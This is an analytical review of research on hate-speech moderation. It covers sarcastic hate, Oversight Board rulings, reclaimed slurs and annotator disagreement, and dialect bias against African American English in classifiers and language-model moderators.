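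The title an entry was posted under mattered a great deal to how annotators labeled it. Under a title about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, a user answers that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators called this sarcastic and harmless. Under another title, about Syrians "invading" a beach in Istanbul, a user calls the Syrians "our brothers" and asks whether, tired from the war, they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The annotators labeled this entry hateful because the title makes it mockery, though someone who saw only the entry might take it for sympathy.

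Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm, so the annotators agreed better on whether an entry was hostile than on whether it was sarcastic. *AHA-Memes* (2026) reports a similar result for Arabic memes, with agreement of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful and 0.67 on whether a harmless one was humour, sarcasm or something else. Annotators can apparently tell that a meme isn't an attack without agreeing on what kind of joke it is. These were small teams of trained native speakers, and crowd workers would probably agree less.

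The classifiers did much worse than the people. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained four of them on existing Turkish hate speech datasets and gave them the title along with the entry. The classifiers caught 66 to 82 percent of the plainly worded hate but only 29 to 40 percent of the sarcastic hate. All four missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. Many of these 41 contained mock praise or an implied threat.

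GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3, which had no special training for the task, erred in the other direction. GPT-4.1 caught 82 percent of the sarcastic hate, but it also flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries (55 percent), compared with 26 percent of the harmless entries without sarcasm. Much of what the two models wrongly flagged was sarcastic political criticism. Llama-3.3's F1 on the sarcastic entries was 0.62, and flagging all of them would have scored 0.64. Both models were well over a year old by then, and the researchers had deliberately looked for difficult material, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary comment sections. They do show that a model can do well on plain hate, where GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.90, and still be close to useless on sarcastic entries.

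Whether readers perceive irony also depends on where they come from. The EPIC corpus contains 3,000 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in Australian, British, Indian, Irish and American English. Native speakers from each of the five countries labeled them as ironic or not, according to *Linguistic Fingerprint in Transformer Models* (2024). Simona Frenda and colleagues built a corpus of this kind and report in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) that perceptions of irony varied with nationality and generation, even among speakers of the same language. They studied irony in general, so the size of the effect for hateful irony remains unknown, but companies still have reason to be cautious about sending British or Indian jokes to annotators in a single other country.

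### Two cases before the Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, has an independent Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions to remove posts and can overrule them. The Board publishes its reasons, so readers can see which facts made an ambiguous post clear.

In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. It recommended appealing to emotion over intellect and treated truth as unimportant. The user added no comment, and Facebook removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) explains that the company counted any quotation from a person on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person, unless the post made another purpose explicit. In the terms above, this rule treated mention as use by default. Moderators looked only at the post itself when applying it.

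The user said the post was meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency with fascism. Comments from the user's friends showed that they had understood it that way, as Facebook conceded. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post, relying on the friends' responses, the user's location, the timing during an election campaign and the quotation itself, which did not promote Nazi ideology. The first three of these lie outside the post. But the Board accepted that moderators working at scale may sometimes have to remove posts about dangerous organisations when they have too little context.

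In December 2023, after that ruling, the Board overturned the removal of four more posts with a Goebbels quotation, this time a line about lies becoming truth through repetition. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024) records the Board's complaint that Meta still failed to distinguish support for dangerous figures from neutral or critical discussion of them. In *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023), Meta called the posts neutral and informative.

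The other case concerned the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating character cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. A user in the United States replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labeled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Two Facebook moderators found that it broke two different rules. Facebook settled on hate speech, arguing that the character could be either condemning the statements or embracing them.

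A majority of the Oversight Board disagreed. According to the *"Two buttons" meme* decision, they relied on the meme's convention, which is to expose a contradiction and not to endorse the options. The flag showed whose contradiction it was, and Turkey's official position on the genocide made the accusation recognisable. The user had also put a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically, above the picture. The majority concluded that the user was mocking the Turkish government for both denying and justifying the genocide, and the Board had the comment restored.

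The user had posted the meme in reply to a picture of a person in a niqab, on a page about religion. Reading the whole thread would not have helped an annotator who knew neither the meme nor Turkish politics. The Board therefore recommended that moderators get access to Facebook's local teams and enough time to consult them.

### Irony as a cover

A minority of the Board would have left the meme down. They thought the user might be embracing the statements and noted that the user had not managed to explain the joke. They argued that satire may be ambiguous but its target should be clear, and here the target could have been either the Turkish government or the Armenians. They also held that the words damage the self-respect of people whose ancestors suffered the genocide.

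Evidence supports their first point. People do express sincere hate ironically, as in the 94 sarcastic hateful entries from Ekşi Sözlük. Hate can also look like counterspeech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, includes among the services' types of error hateful comments that a service passed because they seemed to be counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues admit that their remedy might let harmful content spread disguised as counterspeech.

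Facebook responded by requiring writers to declare what they mean. Reporters lose nothing by this, but the majority of the Board pointed out that satire loses its effect if satirists have to explain it. The requirement also does little against liars, who can declare whatever suits them, and the "joked" post about immigrants already includes a declaration of innocence.

Treating all irony as suspect would do no better, because more than half of the sarcastic entries in the Turkish collection were harmless. The three annotators separated harmful from harmless sarcasm fairly reliably by asking what each writer was really claiming. The echo account similarly suggests asking whose view the writer is mocking. The parody in the table clearly mocks a bigot who needs the people he despises, whereas the "joke" mocks nobody's view and makes fun only of immigrants. A clever writer can evade the question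 by inventing a bigot to hide behind, and answering it takes a reader who knows the language and the subject.

The minority's second point does not depend on intent. Meta makes the same argument in *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), saying it bans hate speech even in satire because such speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The majority replied that the comment supported Armenians against the Turkish government, that removing it would not protect them, and that sparing people offence is not by itself a good enough reason to restrict speech. Neither side had much evidence of how Armenians had taken the meme beyond 23 public comments, including one from a descendant of victims.

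Facebook once exempted humour in general from its hate speech rules. It dropped that exemption after a civil rights audit in 2020, saying it could not define what people find funny in a way its moderators could apply at scale. It kept a narrower exemption for satire but left it out of its public rules. Engadget's *Facebook will add 'satire exception' to its community standards* reports that the company agreed to publish the satire exemption after the ruling. *Adding Context to User Appeals* also describes Meta's commitment to let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post.

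An annotation form could address both of the minority's concerns by asking separately what the writer is doing with the words and how members of the group would feel on reading them. With a single "hateful" box, an annotator who sees a well-meant but painful joke has to choose which concern to record. Separate questions matter most for slurs. Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether even mentioning certain slurs is acceptable when a milder form is available, and the same word may be acceptable from one speaker but not from another.

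## Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use to express pride or camaraderie. Two Black friends may greet each other with a word that would be abuse from a white stranger, though transcripts of the two greetings could be identical. As with the wink, the difference lies in who is speaking, to whom and under which shared convention.

Most of the evidence in English concerns the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur for gay men, not the swear word).

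### Pride, camaraderie and echo

Philosophers disagree about what happens to a slur when a group reclaims it. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares two leading accounts, by Robin Jeshion and Claudia Bianchi.

Jeshion holds that a reclaimed slur gains a new meaning. A few speakers use the word in a novel way, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention governs it. The old meaning often survives alongside the new one for a long time, so the word is ambiguous.

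Reclamation can happen in two ways. In pride reclamation, members of the group openly adopt the word and present it to everyone as an apt name for themselves. The standard example is "queer". Activists at the 1990 Gay Pride parade in New York handed out flyers titled "Queers Read This", and today a straight professor can teach queer studies without insulting anybody. In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the standard example, members use the word among themselves to express solidarity against oppression and do not offer it to outsiders. Jeshion adds that pride reclamation is usually sincere from the start, whereas the first insular uses tend to be ironic and mock the insult.

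On this account, how much an annotator needs to know about the author depends on the word. An outsider's neutral use of "queer" is unremarkable, so the text may be enough. With the n-word, the annotator has to know whether the author is Black. Annotators also have to know how far a word has been reclaimed, because some people kept using "queer" as an insult while others were reclaiming it.

Bianchi explains reclaimed uses of slurs without assuming that the words have gained a new meaning. She builds on Sperber and Wilson's theory of irony, in which speakers echo a thought to show their attitude to it. Jusińska retells Bianchi's example of two gay friends, Al and Bob, discussing a new colleague, Tom. Al says he is sure that Tom is a f\*g. He is asserting that Tom is gay, but he is also echoing the view that gay people deserve contempt, and Bob understands that Al finds this view stupid or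 shameful.

An annotator who follows Bianchi needs to know the speaker's attitude to the insult. Belonging to the group it targets is strong evidence of that attitude, but not the same thing. A straight colleague might reject homophobia as firmly as Al does, but someone who overheard him using the word couldn't easily tell. Public social media posts are constantly read by people in the same position, including annotators.

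Jusińska argues that the two accounts fit together. Echoing explains how the first reclaimers make themselves understood, and the slur acquires its new meaning as their use spreads. Bianchi herself accepts that "gay" has completed this process and that using it no longer echoes anything. If Jusińska is right, annotation guidelines for a slur can go out of date, because annotators may need information about the author to judge the same sentence in one decade but not in the next.

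### Why belonging is not enough

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore raised a problem for the idea that a reclaimed slur has two meanings. Anyone can use "mouse" for the animal or for the computer accessory, so if a slur also had two meanings, anyone should be able to use the friendly one. Kate Ritchie answers that the friendly meaning contains an unspoken "we". When a woman uses the b-word in a reclaimed way, she conveys roughly that "we women are laudable for being women", and a man can't convey this because he isn't part of that "we".

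Cepollaro (2017), in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, considers the hidden pronoun unnecessary. The Italian word "lei" can mean "she" or a formal "you", and listeners tell which one a speaker means from how formally they and the speaker normally address each other. Social facts about the speaker therefore already settle ambiguities unrelated to slurs.

Cepollaro proposes that a reclaimed use succeeds when the audience accepts that the speaker rejects the bigotry behind the word. She calls this standing "authoritativeness". Belonging to the group is the safest way to have it, but not the only way. She imagines two gay men who each refer to a mutual friend with the f-slur. John has spent his life fighting homophobia. Peter has told very few people that he is gay and avoids the subject. Their friend Bob, who knows that both are gay, would have no doubts about John but would feel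 uneasy about Peter. Readers may not share this intuition, and a thought experiment is weak evidence about how people react. If she is right, a dataset that recorded both speakers as "gay" would still omit the difference in standing that Bob responds to.

Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders can occasionally reclaim slurs too. Good intentions alone are not enough for this. Cepollaro describes a scene from the television series *Treme* in which a white man who identifies with Black New Orleans says the n-word in a bar and gets punched, even though he is explicitly quoting a Black character. With some slurs, whether even a clear mention is acceptable depends on who is speaking.

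In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt offers one explanation of why the speaker matters so much. She holds that someone who uses a slur takes a dominant role and casts the target in a subordinate one. If so, a speaker who belongs to the targeted group would have trouble claiming dominance with a word that also puts her down. But group members can still have power over one another in other ways, such as through wealth, so this explanation doesn't imply that every in-group use is harmless.

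### Twenty-one annotators and 300 posts

The usual remedy is to recruit annotators from the targeted group, which assumes that they will agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

Chance and colleagues built on a 2024 study of slurs for LGBTQ people by Rebecca Dorn and colleagues. They report that Dorn's group found that hate speech classifiers and language models disproportionately flagged harmless uses of slurs by gender-queer authors, even when told the author's identity. Human annotators in that study were much less likely to call a slur harmful when its author belonged to the group it targets. Chance and colleagues extended the approach beyond the language of queer communities to words that Black people and women have reclaimed.

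They collected about 12,000 Twitter posts, added examples from existing hate speech datasets and selected 100 texts for each of the three slurs. The 21 annotators came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each judged all 100 texts for one word. Six people took the f-word, nine the b-word and six the n-word. (One passage of the paper swaps the first two group sizes, but the label counts fit these.)

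The annotators saw only the text and could not know who had written it, so the researchers asked them to judge every post twice. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author was an outsider. They also judged whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at, and which of Jeshion's two kinds of reclamation was present, if either.

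| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments in favour of reporting, in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Judgments in favour of reporting, out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement on the kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on reporting, in-group author | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on reporting, out-group author | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

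The percentages are calculated from the paper's label counts, excluding blank answers. For the f-word and the n-word, the share of judgments in favour of reporting the same posts roughly doubled when annotators supposed a different author. The effect was smaller for the b-word, which one would expect because, as Chance and colleagues note, people of all genders now use the word and companies put it in product names.

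Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not exceed 0.33 on any question. Crowd workers judging personal attacks on Wikipedia had reached 0.45. When asked about the kind of reclamation, annotators were unanimous for only 3 to 7 percent of posts, and for almost all of those everybody chose "neither".

It is surprising that agreement was lowest on reporting, because the norm against outsiders using the n-word is about as strong as any norm about language. But an alpha of −0.06 could reflect firm, opposed views rather than careless answers. If three of six annotators reported every use by an outsider and the other three reported none, each would be following a consistent rule, yet alpha would be about −0.2. The published scores do not show whether the annotators split like this.

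Some disagreements came from missing background. One post joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. A few posts did not use the word as a slur, since the b-word can mean a female dog and the f-word is British slang for a cigarette.

Others came from people's own histories with the word. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators. One, a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans, so they were something of an outsider to a word they had been recruited to judge as an insider. Another treated the spelling of the n-word as a clue, because the "-a" form is more often reclaimed and the "-er" form more often malicious. People who discussed the b-word noticed a generational difference, with older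 speakers using it mainly as an insult.

With only six or nine annotators per word, one unusual annotator can move a score considerably. All of the annotators had links to AI research, and the researchers gave them no training. The researchers chose posts that Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier, had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the collection does not represent ordinary use. Training would probably raise agreement, as it seems to have done for the Turkish team that judged sarcasm. But guidelines for reclaimed slurs would have to say, for instance, whether a trans person can reclaim the f-word, and the annotators would then be agreeing with whoever wrote the guidelines.

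### The author Perspective cannot see

For each post, Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective's identity attack score (separate from its toxicity score) and the share of annotators who would report the post. If one annotator in six would report it (0.17) and Perspective returns 0.70, the distance is 0.53.

| Mean distance from Perspective | F-word | B-word | N-word | All three |
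|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing an in-group author | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Supposing an out-group author | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' ratings when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post, and nearly all of the difference comes from posts containing the n-word. Perspective scored every one of those posts at 0.40 or higher. The posts it overrated most, compared with annotators who imagined an in-group author, included "I'm a big black b\*tch and I love it!" and a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once.

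Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective's model is calibrated to assume that the author is an outsider, but the numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Perspective receives no information about authors, and any system that gives the n-word high scores will end up closer to whichever set of human answers is higher. The comparison also treats a Perspective score as a share of people, which Hartmann and colleagues argue it is not. Either way, a Black user who posts the word among friends gets a score that fits annotators' views of a stranger using it.

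### Eight newer systems

Since Perspective closes at the end of 2026, platforms have to decide what to use instead. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether eight systems based on language models could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses in the same 300 posts, taking the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer. Four of the systems were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI.

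For the three words together, Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was below zero for nearly every system. The moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than the general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is built on, while WildGuard came last.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones as harmful. Its developers made it to check requests to chatbots, so this use was outside its purpose. But a platform that replaced Perspective with WildGuard would lose every reclaimed post in this collection, and WildGuard has no written policy that the platform could edit to fix this.

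Several of the other systems take written instructions, so Chance and Chang tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory." It improved the results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations of their decisions repeated the vocabulary of the definitions regardless of the label.

ShieldGemma, a model that reads a policy and returns the probability that a text violates it, improved the most. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for detecting reclaimed language rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

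The improvement comes mostly from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient, and the new policy text did little to help it tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the probability fell more for derogatory posts (0.05 against 0.02). Part of the gap between the overall drops probably comes from the mix of words, since annotators judged most n-word posts to be reclaimed and most b-word posts not to be.

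About 59 percent of the posts count as reclaimed, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. That F1 is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were more accurate than this program.

### How much the audit can show

The correct answers in this audit are majority votes among annotators who barely agreed. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation, so that annotators in effect chose between "reclaimed" and "neither", alpha was 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word. When annotators agree no better than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent system could not match it reliably.

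Chance and Chang found that the systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and they argue, as one of their main conclusions, that the burden falls disproportionately on Black users. That may well be true, and Perspective's high scores for the n-word support it. But the annotators also agreed most about the b-word and least about the n-word, so unreliable labels would produce the same ranking. WildGuard's failure is firmer evidence, because WildGuard flags nearly everything and would fail however the labels were assigned.

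A second difficulty is that only the longer of the two prompts that Chance and Chang publish tells the model to assume that the author belongs to the group. The annotators made this assumption when deciding whether a use was reclaimed, so models given the shorter prompt were answering a different question. This is the mismatch described earlier between the context given to annotators and to models. Some of the benefit that Chance and Chang credit to definitions may come from telling the model who was speaking.

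Chance and Chang also counted every "neither" as derogatory, so a post about cigarettes, which is neither reclaimed nor an insult, would become a derogatory one. A use can also be both reclaimed and derogatory. Annotators called the n-word derogatory in 276 of 600 judgments but chose "neither" in only 161, so in at least 115 judgments they considered it both. Their instructions allowed this, saying that "derogatory" could include mock rudeness, as when friends insult each other for fun. Chance and Chang acknowledge that their two categories flatten such distinctions.

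Most of the models date from 2024, and several are small by current standards. Newer ones probably recognise more song lyrics, jokes and spellings. They still can't recover the author's identity from a post that contains no sign of it, so at best they can recognise that the post is ambiguous.

### Queer slang beyond slurs

Another dataset has more dependable labels for the narrower purpose of counting false positives. For *SLAyiNG* (2025), Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues collected 3,405 sentences from film and television subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, containing more than 500 terms of queer slang. Some of the terms are reclaimed slurs, but many are not. The public dataset contains only sentences the researchers judged harmless, so any sentence a classifier flags is a false positive by their judgment.

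One classifier, which was trained on comments released by Jigsaw and which its developers use to filter training data for language models, flagged 7.81 percent of the sentences. The other, a version of HateBERT trained to catch implicit hate, flagged 31.16 percent. Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but harmless expressions such as "throw shade", meaning to insult somebody subtly, could score just as high. Many of these expressions come from drag culture and have roots in African American and Latine communities. Filtering training data this way leaves a language model with fewer examples of how queer people talk among themselves.

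Veloso and colleagues asked 33 volunteers with varied gender identities and sexualities to check part of the collection, and compared their answers with those of the main annotator. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is less affected than kappa when one answer is much more common than the others. Agreement was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful and only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group.

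That is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that annotators need to know who is speaking. These volunteers mostly agreed with the main annotator about harm, though they agreed very little about the author's identity. The result is limited because most of the sentences had already passed a check for harmlessness, which makes agreement easier, and because much queer slang has no hostile meaning. The author's identity presumably matters more when a sentence contains little besides a slur, which is also when the text gives the fewest clues about who wrote it.

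### A post of Arabic insults

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the user explained that they had been abused with one of these words, did not "condone or encourage" using them and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

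The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes what happened next. Two people reported the post for sexual content. One moderator left it up, and another removed it as hate speech. The user appealed, and a third moderator restored it. After a new report, a fourth removed it again, and a fifth rejected the user's second appeal. All five were fluent in Arabic. A majority vote among them would have been three to two for "hate speech", even though the author had stated the purpose of the post in two languages.

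Meta's hate speech policy had two exceptions that covered the post, one for slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and another for quoting hate speech to condemn it. The company eventually agreed that the removal was a mistake, but only because an employee happened to notice it and asked for an internal review. The Oversight Board pointed out that employees are much less likely to notice mistakes with posts that aren't in English or that come from communities with few members on Meta's staff.

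Meta couldn't explain why three moderators had got it wrong, because it did not require them to write down their reasons. It had told the Board that the first removals were based on the pictures of two of the words. The moderators may have recognised a word on Meta's list of slurs and stopped there, or they may have read the caption and not believed it. These failures would call for different remedies, but a record of only "removed" or "restored" doesn't show which one occurred.

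Unlike in the case of the 300 tweets, the moderators had the relevant context, because they could read in the caption what the user was doing with the words. More context would not have helped unless they had the time and the guidance to use it. The guidance was in English, and the Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects that Meta's moderators use.

### Cover for abusers

A rule that excuses reclaimed slurs might also protect people who only pretend to belong to the group. An anonymous troll can write "as a gay man" in front of an insult, and a moderator cannot check whether this is true. The ShieldGemma experiment gives some support to this worry, because instructing the model to accept reclaimed language also made it more likely to accept derogatory posts. Sincere reclamation can also hurt people. Organisations the Board consulted warned against declaring any slur fully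 reclaimed, because some audiences may still hear an insult whatever the speaker intends.

The worry is most serious if group membership excuses everything. The annotators in *IYKYK* did not treat it that way, since they wanted a quarter to two fifths of the posts reported even when they supposed that the author belonged to their own group. A moderator could likewise treat a slur as an attack, whoever sends it, if it is aimed at a stranger who has given no sign of welcoming it, and keep the exception for people who use the word about themselves or with friends. A troll would then gain little by lying about his identity, although he could still post the word with no particular target and claim to be reclaiming it.

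Checking identities would close that gap but put people's privacy and safety at risk. A platform would have to find out who is gay or Black, or guess from people's behaviour. Chance and colleagues oppose having software predict posters' identities because it would support surveillance. In countries that punish people for being gay, a company's list of its gay users could put them in danger. The least intrusive source is probably what people choose to say publicly about themselves, such as their profile biographies, which the MultiPRIDE project has tested as an aid for classifiers.

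Abusers can also exploit strict rules. The owner of the Arabic account told the Board that homophobic trolls regularly reported its posts in large numbers. If moderators remove any post that contains a listed slur, those trolls can silence the people the rule was supposed to protect just by reporting their posts. These users also lose the benefits of reclaiming slurs. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, argues that reclaimed slurs help people build a positive identity and mark the boundaries of their community.

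None of these studies measured how often trolls pretend to be reclaiming a slur, or how many sincere posts a platform removes for each attack it stops. Overall accuracy would not reveal these wrongful removals. If one post in a thousand used a reclaimed slur, a system that removed all of those posts and made no other mistakes would be 99.9 percent accurate. The Oversight Board likewise held that measuring the enforcement of Meta's hate speech rules as a whole was insufficient, and that the company had to consider the effects on particular marginalised groups.

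## Dialect mistaken for hostility

Moderation can also mistake dialect for hostility when people use no slur, quote nobody and make no joke. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among Black Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. It has its own vocabulary and grammar. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "he be working out", which means that he works out regularly. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06.

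An annotator who doesn't know African American English reads "his ass" as crude or contemptuous and marks the tweet offensive. Other annotators do the same with similar tweets, so in the finished dataset the dialect's ordinary forms appear more often under "offensive" than under "not offensive". A classifier trained on that dataset learns to treat those forms as signs of offence. It then flags harmless tweets by people who were never in the dataset, such as someone telling a friend whom they saw yesterday.

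A woman who reclaims the b-word is drawing on its history as an insult, and readers have to know something about her to understand it. The speaker who saw him yesterday is using ordinary AAE, and an annotator who knows the dialect can understand her from the text alone. That knowledge is easier to supply than knowledge about each speaker, because an annotator can learn a dialect once and apply it to every tweet. The two problems overlap in the n-word, which is both a reclaimed slur and an everyday word for many AAE speakers.

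### Two studies from 2019

Sap and colleagues looked for this pattern in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Thomas Davidson's team published one in 2017, with about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni Founta's team published the other in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so Sap and colleagues used a detector that estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE. Su Lin Blodgett's team had built it by matching the locations of about 60 million tweets with census data to estimate which words are associated with which ethnic group. The probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta collection. Its correlations with the hate labels were much weaker (−0.06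 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta), so the annotators seem to have mistaken AAE for rudeness more than for hatred.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, taking the annotators' labels as correct.

| Share of tweets wrongly flagged | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| As offensive (Davidson collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| As abusive (Founta collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

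Overall accuracy hid the problem. The Davidson classifier was right about 94.3 percent of the AAE tweets and only 87.5 percent of the white-aligned ones, yet it wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labeled "offensive". Since it erred on just 5.7 percent of all the AAE tweets in the test data, annotators must have labeled at least about 88 percent of them offensive. A classifier that gives nearly all of them that label will therefore have high accuracy.

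The classifiers behaved the same way on new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 39 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 19 percent for white-aligned tweets. The comparison depends on Sap and colleagues' untested assumption that no dialect is more toxic than another on average.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test on five collections, including the same two. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users whose language the Blodgett detector classed as mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier gave Black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often. Because the n-word (spelled with "-a") was about fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned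 tweets, they then repeated the test using only tweets that contained a particular word.

The table shows how many times as often the classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Collection and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
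| Davidson: hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hateful | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink when both groups of tweets contain the same word, so a few words account for much of the original difference. But some gaps remain, and one grows. Tweets that share one word can still differ in all their other words.

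Besides misreading by annotators, another possible cause is how the tweets were collected. Davidson's team searched for terms from an online list of hate speech, and AAE speakers use some of those terms harmlessly, so the search brought in many of their tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier could learn to link AAE with abuse even from perfect labels, if the search finds mostly abusive AAE tweets and misses the harmless ones. The gap also appeared with expert annotators. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled the Waseem collection, and the classifier trained on it flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

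### Telling annotators the dialect

The best evidence that annotators' ignorance contributes to mistaking dialect for hostility is an experiment by Sap and colleagues. Three separate groups of crowd workers, 334 people in all, judged whether each of 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect the detector had inferred, and the third also saw a description of the author's race, such as "likely Black/African American".

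| AAE tweets that workers called offensive | Tweet only | Dialect given | Race given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves.

Along with a fact about the author, the workers got instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some of the drop may come from workers following this hint. Sap and colleagues add that people may want to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of their workers were white.

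Telling annotators an author's race could also replace one stereotype with another. A worker who thinks "this is just how Black people talk" might excuse a real threat, which would lower the ratings just as better understanding would. The published results combine all AAE tweets, so they don't distinguish these two causes. Harris and colleagues warn that abuse within Black communities, such as abuse of Black women or Black LGBT people, is easy to overlook among false positives, and it would be just as easy to overlook if annotators excused everything in AAE.

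A better test, which none of these studies ran, would first have AAE speakers label a set of tweets that includes some hostile ones. It would then teach some annotators what the dialect forms mean without mentioning race, and count both the harmless tweets they still flag and the hostile ones they now miss.

It is also not entirely clear who counts as an outsider. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate fifteen posts, five of them in AAE and without swearing. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, 173 people rated a larger set of posts, some of them vulgar, and their ratings of AAE again did not differ significantly by race. Conservative raters found the AAE posts more offensive, though the effect was small.

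These results count against the simple explanation that white annotators misread AAE and Black annotators understand it. Ignorance of the dialect may still matter, since the studies recorded raters' race and beliefs but not whether they spoke AAE. But recruiting annotators by race may not eliminate the problem.

### Dialect, topic or swearing

The Blodgett detector identifies AAE only roughly. It learned its categories from words and neighbourhoods, and its AAE estimate correlates at only 0.21 with Twitter users' self-reported race. If it treats a swear word as a sign of AAE, the detector itself produces part of the link between AAE and "offensive". Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

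Sap and colleagues have two partial answers. They removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations, and almost all of them held. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word. They also ran their classifiers on tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, which avoids the detector. The Davidson classifier gave Black participants' tweets an average probability of 20 percent of being offensive, against 13.5 percent for white participants' tweets. That gap is much smaller than the one between dialects.

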